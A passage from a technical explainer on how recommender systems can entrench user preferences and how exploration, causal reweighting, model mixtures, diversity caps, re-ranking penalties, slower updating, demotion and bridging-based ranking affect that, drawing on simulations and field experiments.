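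| Share of feed split evenly | Lean after six rounds | Lasting lean | Lasting interest in topic A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.89 | 95% |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 82% |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0 | 50% |

Exploration of 10% or 30% weakens the entrenched state but doesn't remove it. The user returns to balance only at 50% or more. A short trial would make 30% look better than it is, because after six rounds the user has moved only slightly more than halfway to where she will settle.

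The operator also has to keep exploration running. If it stops when the user has settled at 0.63, ordinary retraining takes her past 0.9 within three rounds. Exploration of 50% is just enough to bring back a user who is already at 1, but it works very slowly. She is at 0.31 after ten rounds and still at about 0.1 after a hundred. With 70% she gets to 0.07 in ten rounds, but most of her feed is random throughout, which few operators would accept.

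The 50% figure assumes that the feed shows small leans at twice their size. If the feed multiplies small leans by k, an exploration share of e lowers the multiplier to (1 − e)k, and a small lean stops growing once e reaches 1 − 1/k. That is about 17% for a k of 1.2 and about 5% for a k of 1.05. An operator can estimate k by comparing the feeds of users whose interests differ slightly. In the two-topic model, users at 0.1 and −0.1 are 0.2 apart and their feeds are about 0.4 apart, so k is about 2. If the system amplifies strong leans more than weak ones, an exploration share of 1 − 1/k protects only users near balance.

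Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026), in *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, that any positive amount of exploration prevents permanent lock-in. They modelled users who choose among competing channels. A user's chance of engaging with a channel in the next round is a weighted sum of how many of the people who influence her engaged with it, its share of all engagement, and its fixed quality. If quality has no weight, the whole population always ends up on a single channel and stays there. But no monopoly can be permanent if the platform allots exposure partly by popularity and partly by a fixed rule that gives every channel some exposure.

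The two models give different results because they amplify differently. In the channel model, exposure is proportional to popularity, so k is 1 and any exploration takes it below 1. One of the paper's simulations had 500 users and five channels, with popularity given 90% of the weight and other users 10%. Without intervention, one channel took over. When the researchers moved each channel's exposure 15% of the way towards an equal share, which is algebraically the same as 15% exploration split evenly, all five channels stayed near 20% for the 1,500 steps of the run. In the two-topic model, the same 15% would leave the user at 0.84.

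Even where lock-in can't be permanent, it can last a long time. Ravazzi and colleagues proved this for cases where quality has a small weight. With 20 users, three channels of quality 0.5 and a quality weight of 0.001, the chance of leaving a monopoly is between 0.5% and 3% per step, if that weight is small enough for their bounds to apply. The expected wait is then between 33 and 200 steps. The system counts as having left as soon as one user does anything different, so the same channel can go on dominating for much longer. Exploration increases the chance of leaving. They suggest, without fully proving it, that the expected stay is roughly inversely proportional to the combined weight of quality and exploration. An operator who explores with 1% of exposure may therefore see no change during a trial of ordinary length, even though in theory a change must eventually come.

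### Random items can pull users too

It isn't safe to assume, as the table does, that random items are evenly balanced or that the user absorbs them as readily as the rest of her feed.

A uniform draw from a catalogue reproduces its imbalance. Suppose creators have followed demand and 80% of items are now about topic A, so random items have a lean of 0.6. If half the feed is random, every user in the two-topic model ends at about 0.79, including those who initially preferred topic B. To get the results in the table, the operator has to draw evenly across topics, which means defining the topics and deciding that an even split is the right target.

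Users may also skip what doesn't interest them. If the user absorbs only the random items she picks, and picks them in proportion to her interests, the random share reflects her existing lean instead of pulling her towards 0. The multiplier near balance is then 2 − e, which stays above 1 unless the whole feed is random, so exploration slows the change but doesn't prevent it. Whether people take in exploratory items therefore matters as much as how many the system shows, and it can't be determined from exposure logs alone.

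Random exploration can also create a lean by chance. If ten random items split seven to three between two topics, their lean is 0.4. At an exploration share of 10%, they move a perfectly balanced user to a lean of 0.02, which then grows by about 40% a round and reaches 0.11 after five more rounds. Exploration that is too weak to prevent entrenchment can therefore start it. Drawing a fixed number of items from each topic avoids this chance imbalance.

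Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, simulated a platform whose periodic exploration pulled opinions in this way. Opinions and items both ranged from −1 to 1, and all 100 users started at −1. Every fifth step, the platform showed everyone a random item. Otherwise, it repeated the item with the highest click rate so far. After a click, a user's new opinion was a weighted average of her original opinion (40%), other users' opinions (10%) and the item (50%).

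By that rule, a single click on an exploratory item at 0.5 moves a user from −1 to −0.25. If the next item is at −1, she returns almost all the way, because her original opinion still anchors her. The shift lasts only if the exploratory item gets the highest click rate and the platform adopts it. In this simulation, 99 of the users clicked on everything, so click rates were almost no guide to what they liked, and an item could win nearly by chance. Real clicks are more informative. Still, the simulation shows how a temporary experiment can have a lasting influence if the platform keeps whatever happened to perform well. But exploration also made the platform more likely to find items close to users' own opinions than repeating one fixed recommendation did.

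### When repeated exposure builds the habit

In the two-topic model, balanced exposure pulls a user back to balance. Jiang and colleagues considered a harder case, in which showing an item can push interest further in the direction it was already moving. They proved two theorems about an item that the system never stops showing.

The weaker theorem needs very little. If there is a level above which interest always has some chance of rising, and below which it always has some chance of falling, then interest will sooner or later pass any limit in one direction or the other. That condition holds even for an interest that normally drifts back to neutral, because a long enough run of luck will take it arbitrarily far. The stronger theorem is closer to what people mean by entrenchment. It adds that each change is limited in size and that, at extreme levels, interest moves further out by at least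 a fixed amount on average. Interest then runs off towards plus or minus infinity and does not come back. (On a bounded scale, it approaches one of the ends.)

Both theorems hold however the system selects items, as long as it keeps recommending this one. A system that recommends uniformly at random keeps recommending every item, so even total randomness only slows the drift.

The team compared the speeds in a simulation. At each of 5,000 steps, the system showed one user five of 100 items. Her chance of clicking rose with her interest in the item. Each item had its own step size, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. A click changed her interest by that amount, and ignoring the item changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Items with a positive step size were habit-forming, since a click made the next click more likely. Her interest in items with a negative step size tended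 back to neutral.

Over 30 runs, interests moved fastest under an algorithm that was given the step sizes and always showed the most habit-forming items. An algorithm that was given the user's current interests and showed her favourites came second, followed by Thompson sampling, upper confidence bounds and random choice. Under all of them except random choice, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five most strongly reinforced items. Uncertainty-based exploration therefore delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it, as one would expect from methods that stop exploring once their estimates are certain enough.

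A little randomness can even make the drift worse. When the researchers added noise to the algorithm that knew the user's interests, small amounts sped up the drift and larger amounts slowed it again. Without noise, the algorithm keeps showing whatever the user liked best at the start, which may not be especially habit-forming. Suppose one item has an initial interest of 0.9 and a step of 0.001, and another has an initial interest of 0.5 and a step of 0.01. Each showing of the second item raises interest in it about six times as much on average, but the noiseless algorithm never shows it while the first ranks higher. With noise, the algorithm sometimes shows the second item, and once interest in it has grown enough, ranks it above the first. An operator who measures exploration by the engagement it discovers would count this as a success.

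The paper favours combining continuous exploration with a steady supply of new items, so that no item appears often enough to build a habit. If the system shows five items per round and no item may appear more than 50 times, it needs at least one new item every ten rounds for as long as it runs. If the pool grows ever more slowly, the system will eventually exceed any fixed cap.

In a simulation of 10,000 steps, a pool of items that grew with the square root of time was enough to stop the drift under random choice and nearly enough under upper confidence bounds, which had to try every new item first. Thompson sampling needed five new items per step, as many as the system showed at each step. The two algorithms that exploited perfect knowledge drifted at every rate of growth because they kept returning to the same items instead of switching to new ones.

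The argument works best for habits that attach to single items, such as a song or a game, and is much weaker for habits that attach to topics. If a user has come to care only about topic A, adding thousands of new videos a day about topic A gives them no reason to care about anything else. In the theorems, an "item" is anything whose appeal changes with exposure, so if the habit attaches to a topic, the pool of topics has to grow.

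### What Google's experiments measured

A Google team also focused on new content in a series of experiments on one of the largest short-video platforms. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain that ordinary A/B tests of exploration tend to show no effect on engagement or a negative one, because the losses are immediate while the benefits arrive later and reach both groups. They therefore divided the content along with the users. For instance, 5% of users saw only their own 5% of the videos, and the comparison group had an equally small catalogue.

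One group had slots reserved for new and little-seen videos. A video left those slots once it had collected a set number of positive interactions, and the team counted only the interactions it received afterwards. Within seven days, 119% more videos had passed 100 interactions than in the comparison group, and 59% more had passed 1,000. After three months, the gains were 48% at 10,000 interactions, 51% at a million and 54% at ten million. The gap widened over time, partly because creators in the exploration group produced more videos that found an audience.

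This is strong evidence that popularity on the platform had depended partly on who got an early chance. It is much weaker evidence about users' tastes, because the system filled the reserved slots with videos similar to what each user had already watched. Someone who had drifted towards one topic could therefore have received new videos on that topic.

The team came closest to measuring breadth in a separate test of a different method. The team applied a form of Thompson sampling to the model's predictions of whether a user would finish a video, and ran an ordinary A/B test for six weeks with 0.3% of traffic in each group. Users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics, which would be half a topic more for someone who previously reacted to 40. This method had a far smaller effect on content. When the team tested it with divided catalogues, the number of videos passing 100 interactions in a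 week rose by 5.3%.

The algorithm's uncertainty helps explain why the effect on users was small. This uncertainty was greater for newer videos (a rank correlation of −0.35 with age) and less popular ones (−0.26 with popularity), but almost unrelated to how active a user was (0.02). The system was exploring videos it had little data on, regardless of who was watching. Narrowing interests would not have led it to show a long-standing user more variety.

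To connect content with satisfaction, the team ran the reverse experiment, hiding a different random part of the catalogue from each user in the treatment groups for four weeks. The number of daily users with satisfying interactions, as predicted from survey answers, fell. The drop grew over the four weeks and was larger when more of the catalogue was hidden. Su and colleagues inferred that enlarging the pool of content that finds an audience would raise satisfaction. That is plausible, but it assumes that adding content has the opposite effect of removing it, and they acknowledge that the benefit may level off.

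A further experiment trained one model on data from a group with exploration and another on data from a group without it, then served both models without exploration. The model trained on exploratory data produced higher satisfaction, and the difference grew over three months. So exploration improved the model even for users who received no exploration themselves. But these experiments all measured content, engagement and satisfaction, and none tested whether exploration undoes a shift in users.

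### Correcting the log instead of the feed

If the main benefit of exploration is better data, an operator might get it by correcting the data already in the log. Suppose 1,000 fans of a film would rate it 5 and 1,000 other people would rate it 1. The system recommends the film to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others, and collects 900 ratings of 5 and 100 ratings of 1. The average in the log is 4.6, but the average across all 2,000 people would be 3. If the operator divides each rating's weight by the probability that the system would recommend the film to that person, each group counts as 1,000 people and the weighted average is 3.

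Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, extended this weighting to systems that retrain many times. They reason that past ratings influence the next recommendations only through the model fitted to them, so an operator who knows the probability that model assigned to each recommendation can adjust for its influence on the log. The operator does this by changing the weights in the training loss, which works with most existing recommenders.

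Weighting cannot fully replace exploration. If the system had no chance of showing an item to a user, there is no observation of her reaction to weight. Very small chances are nearly as bad, because a single stray click on an item shown with a probability of one in a thousand counts a thousand times. Krauth and colleagues relaxed the requirement so that each pairing of user and item needs a positive probability in at least one round, which allows for systems that never recommend the same item twice. A strict ranking that always shows the top ten still fails this requirement for items that never reach the top ten. Designers usually meet it by adding a small amount of deliberate randomness and recording the probabilities.

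In two simulated environments, the method predicted ratings more accurately than plain retraining on the accumulated log, though a model trained on uniformly random data generally did even better. The paper also reports that where the feedback loop had made different users' recommendations increasingly similar (homogenisation), the correction reduced this effect.

But the relaxed version assumes that a user's reaction to a given recommendation stays the same from one round to the next, and a user shift is a change in that reaction. Krauth and colleagues note that the fitted model can include time to follow changing preferences. It would then estimate the changed preferences correctly, and the system would serve them. Causal weighting corrects the system's estimate of what people like, but it doesn't undo the changes the system has caused in their preferences. For example, if a user in the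 two-topic model has moved from 0.2 to 0.9, a correctly weighted log gives an estimate of 0.9.

Weighting is therefore useful for loops in which the system has misjudged what a user likes. If it wrongly concluded that she cares only about drama because it never showed her anything else, better estimates will lead it to offer her science fiction, without her preferences having to change. If she has really stopped enjoying science fiction, the same correction will confirm that she has.

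### Randomising over trained models

Randomising over models has the strongest mathematical guarantee of the four procedures. Farina and Perdomo showed that a mixture of the successive models from a no-regret learner (one that does nearly as well over time as the best single model in hindsight) is performatively stable however people respond. Stable here means only that no single model would have had a lower loss on the data the mixture produced.

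The proof requires almost no assumptions about people. A no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next data, and users who react to models cannot cause more regret than that opponent could. The average gap between the mixture and the best alternative is therefore at most the learner's total regret divided by the number of rounds.

In the earlier case where retraining on the latest data makes predictions alternate between 0 and 1, retraining on all the data so far makes them approach one half. A random draw from those predictions is almost stable and almost optimal.

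This good outcome is not guaranteed. In the example from Miller and colleagues, gradient descent, a no-regret method, always moves the parameter towards 0, which gives the worst model in the range. The mixture therefore comes to consist mostly of models with parameters near 0.

The result is similar in the two-topic model. If the operator draws each round's model at random from all the models so far, the older ones slow the user's shift a little because they were fitted when she was closer to balance. After six rounds she is at 0.62 on average, instead of 0.90. But newer models, each fitted to a more extreme user, keep joining the mixture, and she still ends at 1.

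Stability may also take many deployments to reach. With a loss whose slope is at most 1 and parameters that range over a width of 1, the bound on the gap for gradient descent is 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of models, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 would take 22,500 models. Strongly curved losses need far fewer, about 340 if the curvature is also 1. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large social media platform might manage only a few dozen deployments a year, and give a method that needs far fewer.

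The method deploys a model, measures which way the loss slopes on the resulting data, and uses that slope to rule out part of the remaining range of parameters. After enough rounds, it calculates how often to use each of the models it has tried. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, it needs about d × ln(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the acceptable gap. The paper also proves that, for sufficiently small gaps, no method can do much better in the worst case. With a gap of 0.01, the formula gives about 46 deployments for ten parameters and 4.6 million for a million parameters, so the method saves deployments only for small models or for the handful of settings that an operator tunes on top of a large one.

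Farina and Perdomo show that when feedback is weak enough for the older convergence results to apply, the operator can average the parameters of the mixture their method produces and deploy the resulting model instead of randomising. This single model is stable to the same accuracy. When the loss is not convex, the guarantee can fail, and they construct a case in which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 0.25. The losses of deep neural networks are generally not convex in their parameters, so the theorem does not directly cover the models that most large recommenders use.

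## Setting diversity constraints and exposure limits

Exploration adds items to a feed partly to find out how people respond to them, whereas a diversity constraint limits how far the system can concentrate the feed on one kind of content, however accurate its model of the user is. A constraint can therefore work in the two-topic model, where the operator has nothing left to learn. The main methods are capping a topic's share of the feed, penalising items that resemble those just shown, demoting one kind of content for people who see a lot of it, and updating each user's profile more slowly.

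### Capping a topic's share

To apply a cap, the operator sorts items into categories, sets a maximum share for any one category, and fills the remaining places with the best items from the others. In the two-topic model, a cap of 70% on either topic keeps the lean of the feed at or below 0.4. After five rounds, a user who starts at 0.2 reaches 0.39, and a user who is already at 0.95 when the cap takes effect falls to 0.42. Both eventually settle at 0.4.

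If the operator then lifts the cap, ordinary retraining moves her lean from 0.4 to above 0.9 in five rounds. The cap weakens the entrenched state while in force but doesn't eliminate it. A lower cap weakens it more (a 60% cap leaves her with a lasting lean of 0.2), but only an even split brings her back to balance.

The cap also affects people whose preferences the system did not cause. Someone who arrives with 90% of her interest in topic A ends up with 70%, a shift caused by the operator. He can avoid this by basing each user's limit on her behaviour when she joined. A limit of 60% on topic A would keep the user who started at 0.2 at 0.2. But if he recalculates a user's limit from last month's behaviour, the limit rises as she drifts, and a user who has reached 0.9 stays at 0.9.

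The choice of categories matters as much as the number. If "sport" is one category, a user's feed can narrow from ten sports to one without reaching the cap. When this happens, the cap rarely takes effect while shares within the category become more unequal. The operator also has to decide which items to count. A 70% cap on a page of 20 items allows 14 on topic A, and if those fill the first 14 places, a user who stops scrolling there has seen nothing else. The operator can detect this by comparing topic A's share of the items served with its share of the items users viewed.

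With many categories, an operator can set a minimum entropy instead of a cap. Entropy is −Σ vᵢ ln vᵢ, where vᵢ is the share of category i, and it is highest when all shares are equal. For two topics, a 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.61 out of a possible 0.69. An entropy minimum can be a loose limit. With ten topics, a minimum set at half the highest possible entropy still allows one topic a share of about 74%.

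In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2022) applied a diversity floor to what a user consumes, which is stricter than applying it to what the system shows. In their model, preferences depend on the proportions of the user's past choices. After choosing topic A 1,000 times, a user would need to choose something else 1,000 times to return to an even history. They argue that a diversity floor keeps users out of histories that are slow to reverse, and they give an algorithm for operating under one. Its average loss of reward shrinks towards zero, compared with the best sufficiently varied consumption that is available whatever the user's history. This guarantee concerns the operator's reward, and it requires that a user always have some minimum chance of picking any item on the menu.

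### Penalising similar items

A re-ranking penalty has no fixed limit. It makes each further item of the same kind harder to place. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, give a simple form, written as a bonus for difference:

score = relevance + ρ × Σ (1 − similarity to each recently shown item)

The sum runs over a list of recent items, and ρ sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose nine of the last ten items were about topic A and one was about topic B, with a similarity of 1 within a topic and 0 between topics. A new item about A gets a bonus of ρ, and a new item about B gets 9ρ. If the A item has a relevance score of 0.9 and the B item has 0.4, the system shows the B item once ρ exceeds 0.0625.

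The penalty's strength, ρ, has a sharp threshold. In a variant of the two-topic model, relevance equals the user's interest and the system, without a penalty, always shows her favourite topic. If she leans towards topic A by x, A is ahead by x on relevance, and the penalty offsets this once A has appeared x/ρ more times than B among the last ten items. The feed therefore has a lean of about x/(10ρ), up to a maximum of 1. If ρ is 0.1, the feed matches her lean. If ρ is 0.2, it shows half her lean and she returns to balance. If ρ is 0.08, her lean still reaches 1, though it takes 13 rounds to pass 0.9 instead of four. Doubling the number of recent items counted has the same effect as doubling ρ, so an engineer who shortens the list to save computing time can take the penalty below the threshold without changing ρ.

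A poor measure of similarity gives a high diversity score to a feed that people would find repetitive. For example, a measure based only on images would count twenty videos about one conspiracy theory as diverse if their thumbnails differed. The operator can check the measure by asking people to group a sample of items from the feed by similarity, then comparing their groups with the system's scores.

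The image-sharing platform Pinterest reported that removing the diversity component from its home feed increased saves on the first day, but that the effect was negative by the second week. *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* (2026), sysdesign-wiki's summary of the company's account, puts the fall in users' time at more than 2%. A one-day test would therefore have favoured removing the component. In a post copied on enggist, Pinterest's engineers add that when people engage with less varied content, their behaviour trains the system to show even less variety. But the result does not show that anyone's tastes narrowed. Boredom may explain the decline, since Social Media Today quotes Pinterest as saying that visually repetitive content is less engaging and likely to shorten sessions.

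In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) examined whether re-ranking keeps working over many rounds of retraining. They simulated 50 rounds on four datasets. In each round they retrained the recommenders, gave every user a list of 30 items, and added one choice per user to the data. Of the two interventions, xQuAD moved less popular items up the list, while calibration matched the popularity of the recommended items to that of the items the user had chosen before.

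Both interventions reduced the bias towards popular items throughout the 50 rounds on MovieLens-1M, a dense set of film ratings, though only high weights of 0.6 or 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) had a notable effect. On Epinions, a much sparser set of product ratings, the effect was often small even at those weights. The simulated users picked at random from the lists they were shown, and their ratings came from the same distribution for every item, so they had no tastes for the system to shift. The researchers also never withdrew the interventions. The study is therefore evidence that an intervention can keep affecting what a system shows through repeated retraining, but it provides little evidence about shifts in users.

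### Updating the user's profile more slowly

Slower updating makes the system react less to each new click without changing the ranking rule. The operator chooses the learning rate, which sets how far the profile moves after each response, and decides whether that rate falls over time.

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a model of matrix factorisation, a common kind of recommender. The system describes each item by a list of numbers, x, and each user by a list of the same length, u. It multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results to get a score, u·x, which it converts into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. The system is more likely to show items with higher scores.

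Users in the model like items with positive scores somewhat more than the system predicts, and items with negative scores somewhat less. At the sensitivity used in many of the simulations, users respond positively 79% of the time to an item with a predicted probability of 62%. The gap shrinks as opinions become firm, to only half a percentage point at a prediction of 88%.

Training then closes the gap by changing u. An item she likes more than predicted pulls u towards it, and an item she likes less than predicted pushes u away. Either way, the item's score moves further from zero. Write Δ for the average change in u in one step and g(x) for the gap between actual and predicted liking. Then

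u·Δ = learning rate × Σ (chance of showing x) × g(x) × (u·x)

The gap always has the same sign as the score, so no term in the sum is negative, and at least one is positive as long as the items vary in every feature. Since |u + Δ|² = |u|² + 2u·Δ + |Δ|², the user vector gets longer at every step. With a constant learning rate, its length has no upper limit, because the steps don't shrink to zero while the length stays bounded. The vector stays fixed only at u = 0, which represents a user with no preferences, and any disturbance makes it move away from that point.

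The proof that the user vector keeps growing holds for any sequence of positive learning rates, so lowering the rate creates no new resting point. The simulations compared a constant rate of 1 with three slower schedules. The first divided the rate by 2 after 20 steps, by 3 after 40, and so on. The second divided it by the square roots of those numbers, and the third moved the largest entries of u most slowly. All three reduced the growth of the user vector and the concentration of recommendations over the run. But under the first schedule, the rates over 200 steps add up to only about 59, so the slowed system ends roughly where the constant-rate system was after 59 steps and is still moving in the same direction.

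The two-topic model gives a similar result. If the system's estimate moves only a tenth of the way towards the user's current lean in each round, her lean takes 22 rounds to pass 0.9, instead of six. Meanwhile the system becomes less accurate. After six rounds, her lean is 0.48 but the system's estimate is 0.30.

That lag is also a sign that the learning rate is too low. Someone who has taken up a new interest keeps getting recommendations for the old one, and when someone tries to leave an entrenched state, her new clicks do less to change what she is shown. An operator can look for users who repeatedly search for a subject that their feed still leaves out.

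### Removing or demoting one kind of content

In a simulation by Kalimeris and colleagues, reducing the prevalence of problematic content did not stop the system from becoming more likely to recommend it over time. The simulation had 100,000 items, of which 1% stood for problematic content, and users who were drawn to that content from the start. The researchers cut its prevalence in stages to 0.1%, and the probability of recommending it kept rising at every level.

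This is because such a system turns scores into probabilities by giving each item a weight, which at the model's standard setting is e raised to the power of its score. If the problematic items all score 6.9 points above the rest, each has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary item, which is enough to offset a prevalence of 0.1%. At a prevalence of 1%, a lead of 4.6 points would be enough. Removing nine tenths of the problematic items therefore raises the required lead by only 2.3 points, and scores that keep spreading apart will eventually reach it.

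The system first recommended ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones, and after users responded, it moved on to the rarer problematic content. An operator who removes only clear violations and tracks their prevalence would miss this. Interested users' exposure to borderline items is a better warning sign.

Even a platform that never recommends harmful content can lead people to it. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models users who find harmful items only when they reject the recommendations and look elsewhere. If users' tastes are fixed, the platform can reduce harm only by making its recommendations more attractive, so the list that gets the most clicks is also the safest. Adding a penalty for harm to the objective, whatever its size, doesn't change which list is best.

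When tastes do change, the list also affects what users go looking for. Repeatedly choosing the best list for current tastes, then letting tastes settle, still ignores the penalty at every step. Chee and colleagues proved that the result can be worse than the best policy by any amount. In tests using real film ratings and simulated changes in taste, a method that accounted for users' response lowered the chance of a harmful choice among action films from 7.0% to 5.5% and raised clicks from 77% to 81%, but it made almost no difference among fantasy films.

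Personalised demotion lowers the scores of a category of content for the users most exposed to it. The operator chooses the category, the exposure that triggers the rule, the factor by which to multiply scores, and when to stop. In the two-topic model, multiplying topic A's weight by 0.1 moves the tipping point from an even split to a lean of 0.82, where the user's interest in A is ten times her interest in B. A user at 0.7 then moves to 0.61, 0.44, 0.12 and −0.30 over four rounds. If the operator stops after three rounds, ordinary retraining moves her back towards A, but after four it carries her on towards B. She then needs no further intervention to stay away from A, but she ends up at the opposite extreme. That may be acceptable if A is borderline content and B is everything else.

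The same demotion fails for a user at 0.9. Her feed is still 97% topic A, and she keeps moving towards 1. The rule is weakest for the people it is meant for, and an average over all treated users could hide this. The operator should check exposure separately for users who started with the highest exposure.

Kalimeris and colleagues tried demotion on Facebook's video recommendations. Changing the learning rate was not feasible in a live system, so they changed videos' scores instead. A classifier identified videos with borderline nudity that broke no rules. When such videos averaged more than 25% of a user's viewing over a week, the system multiplied those videos' scores by 0.1 in the user's later sessions. The experiment ran for three weeks with 37,000 users each in the treatment and control groups.

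The treatment group saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and its interactions with content overall, such as likes and comments, rose by as much as 2%. This is good evidence that many heavily exposed users did not need the borderline videos to stay engaged. It doesn't show that their preferences changed, because the demotion itself reduced exposure, nobody measured what users wanted, and the paper reports no follow-up after the demotion ended. The widening gap is more suggestive, because the demotion was a multiplication, which takes effect at once. The system may have begun to learn from the reduced exposure, but the experiment could not separate that from other causes.

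### Choosing a mix that leaves preferences alone

The procedures so far counter concentration without specifying where a user's preferences should end up. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, aim to leave her preferences where they were. They represent the user and each item as arrows of length 1. The closer an item's arrow is to hers, the more she likes the item. Seeing an item she likes turns her arrow towards it, and seeing one she dislikes turns her arrow away from it.

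Repeatedly showing a user the available item closest to her preferences changes those preferences, even though it is the natural way to respect them. If the closest item is 30 degrees away, her preferences turn towards it until they match it. With a sensitivity of 0.1, ten showings take them more than half of the way. The operator won't see a problem in the engagement data, because she likes the item more each time. In this model, repeating any item the user mildly likes can produce almost as much engagement as learning what she wants.

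A random mix can hold her in place because the items pull her in different directions. If there are two items, one 30 degrees to each side of her, the system shows each half of the time. If one is 10 degrees to one side and the other is 40 degrees to the other, it shows the nearer one about 74% of the time. With more items and more dimensions, a standard optimisation program can find the proportions if the items surround her closely enough.

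The proof also requires that the operator know the user's initial preferences and that her sensitivity to recommendations decline over time. If her sensitivity stays constant, each new item still moves her preferences away from the target, although they stay near it if the steps are small. Dean and Morgenstern show that an operator could in principle work out initial preferences from exact reactions to a varied enough set of items, but they don't resolve whether this is possible with noisy reactions.

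A system that retrains must keep the preferences it tries to preserve fixed across retraining. If each new model tries to preserve the user's latest preferences, small errors accumulate and become the new baseline. The same mathematics lets an operator choose a different target and move the user's preferences to it. This could help undo an earlier shift, but it can equally be used to steer people.

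### When creators adapt as well

All of these rules assume that varied content will be available. Lin and colleagues model creators as changing along with users. In their model, users move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, while creators move towards viewers who respond well to them and away from those who don't.

A mathematical proof shows that if every creator always has at least some minimum chance of reaching every user, and neither users nor creators change too fast, the system almost always reaches a state it never leaves. In that state, either all users and creators are nearly alike or they form two opposite camps. This happens because some finite series of recommendations leads to such a state from almost any starting point, and a system that gives every recommendation a positive chance will eventually produce that series. Re-ranking for variety and giving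 every creator a little random traffic both leave that chance positive, so neither can prevent the outcome.

The theorem shows only that the diversity rules fail to help, not that they do harm, because an ordinary probabilistic recommender meets the same condition. It also gives no useful time scale. With 100 users and 50 creators, the probability that the proof guarantees for a single required step can be as low as about 10⁻²⁵⁷.

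More of the evidence comes from the simulations. Polarisation appeared within 1,000 steps in nearly all of them, and generally appeared sooner when recommendations were spread more evenly. When every creator reaches a similar mix of users, all creators get similar feedback and change in similar ways. In a simulation that started from real film ratings, a stronger diversity bonus also increased the tendency to polarise.

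Average distance between creators is a poor measure of diversity. If distances run from 0 for identical creators to 2 for opposite ones, two opposite camps of equal size have an average distance of about 1, while camps of 90% and 10% have about 0.36. An operator who tracked this average would count a shift from the 90/10 split to the even split as a gain in diversity.

Lin and colleagues found that limiting each user to a set number of her closest creators could preserve more than two clusters. In one set of simulations, allowing all 50 creators produced complete polarisation (a score of 1.00), allowing ten gave 0.50, and allowing one gave 0.27. But with ten creators or fewer, the variety within each user's recommendations fell to zero. The limit keeps the platform varied by giving each person a narrow feed, so it doesn't help someone whose own interests have narrowed. The simulations also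 polarised less when part of each user's preferences could not change, which is probably more realistic.

### Field experiments with opposing and varied content

Whether a constraint helps depends on how users respond to the content it adds. In the two-topic model, a user's preferences move towards whatever she sees, but in the models of Dean and Morgenstern and of Lin and colleagues, they move away from content she dislikes. If a user preferred topic A, and items on topic B pushed her towards A as much as items on A did, every feed would have the same effect on her and no cap would slow her drift.

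There is some evidence of repulsion. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) cites a 2018 experiment by Bail and colleagues in which conservatives could become more extreme after a social media bot showed them opposing political content. Larger experiments that changed the feed itself have not found this effect.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run around the 2020 US election. For three months, Facebook showed a random half of the participants less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their estimated political leaning. The analysis covered 23,377 people. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The share from sources on the other side was 27.9% instead of 20.7%, and sources with no clear leaning filled the rest of the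 freed space.

The treatment did not detectably change any of eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility between parties and ideological extremity. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them. One likely reason is that political content made up only about 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook. For someone who sees 267 posts a day, the treatment would have removed only three or four like-minded political posts.

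Treated users saw fewer posts from like-minded sources and so engaged with them less in total, but they were more likely to engage with each one they saw. They were also less likely to engage with each post they saw from the other side. A model that learned from those rates would raise its predictions of engagement with like-minded posts. Those higher predictions would work against the constraint, so the operator would have to keep the constraint in force.

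The experiment doesn't show whether years of like-minded content had entrenched any changes in users. Most participants had a long history on the platform, and the researchers note that reducing such content may not reverse the effects of increasing it. The experiment also didn't test retraining at scale, since the treated users were a tiny fraction of the 231 million people in the US who used Facebook each month.

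A newer trial added content instead of demoting it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports in full the test of alternative rankings that Ranking Challenge had summarised. The researchers used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 US election. One of the five treatments, given to 1,444 people, inserted news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, on topics that matched each user's interests.

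Hostility between parties fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across all five treatments, and adding news was one of two treatments that individually produced a statistically significant reduction. The Facebook study could have detected an effect of 0.019 on the same kind of measure, so low sensitivity alone does not explain why it found no effect. Adding selected material may work better than diluting existing material, but the two trials also differed in period, platforms and participants.

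Stray and colleagues suspect the effect they measured had stabilized, because users tend to adjust to platform changes within about three months. They call the improvement sustainable as long as the rankings stay in place. The extension worked only on desktop computers and reordered what the platforms' own systems had already selected. Those systems kept learning mostly from people outside the trial, and the final survey took place while the treatments were still running.

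## Ranking by approval across opposed groups

Bridging-based ranking scores each item by how well it does among people who usually disagree with one another, and puts the items that both sides value at the top. A diversity constraint controls the mix of items in a feed but not what each item is like, so a feed split evenly between two parties can meet the constraint even if every post attacks the other party. A bridging-based feed needn't be varied, since a feed of only dog videos would score well if everyone liked them.

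*Bridging-Based Ranking*, a policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center, argues that ranking decides which politicians, journalists and entertainers get attention, and that ranking by engagement rewards those who divide people. Bridging, which rewards posts that draw positive reactions from diverse audiences, would counter that incentive.

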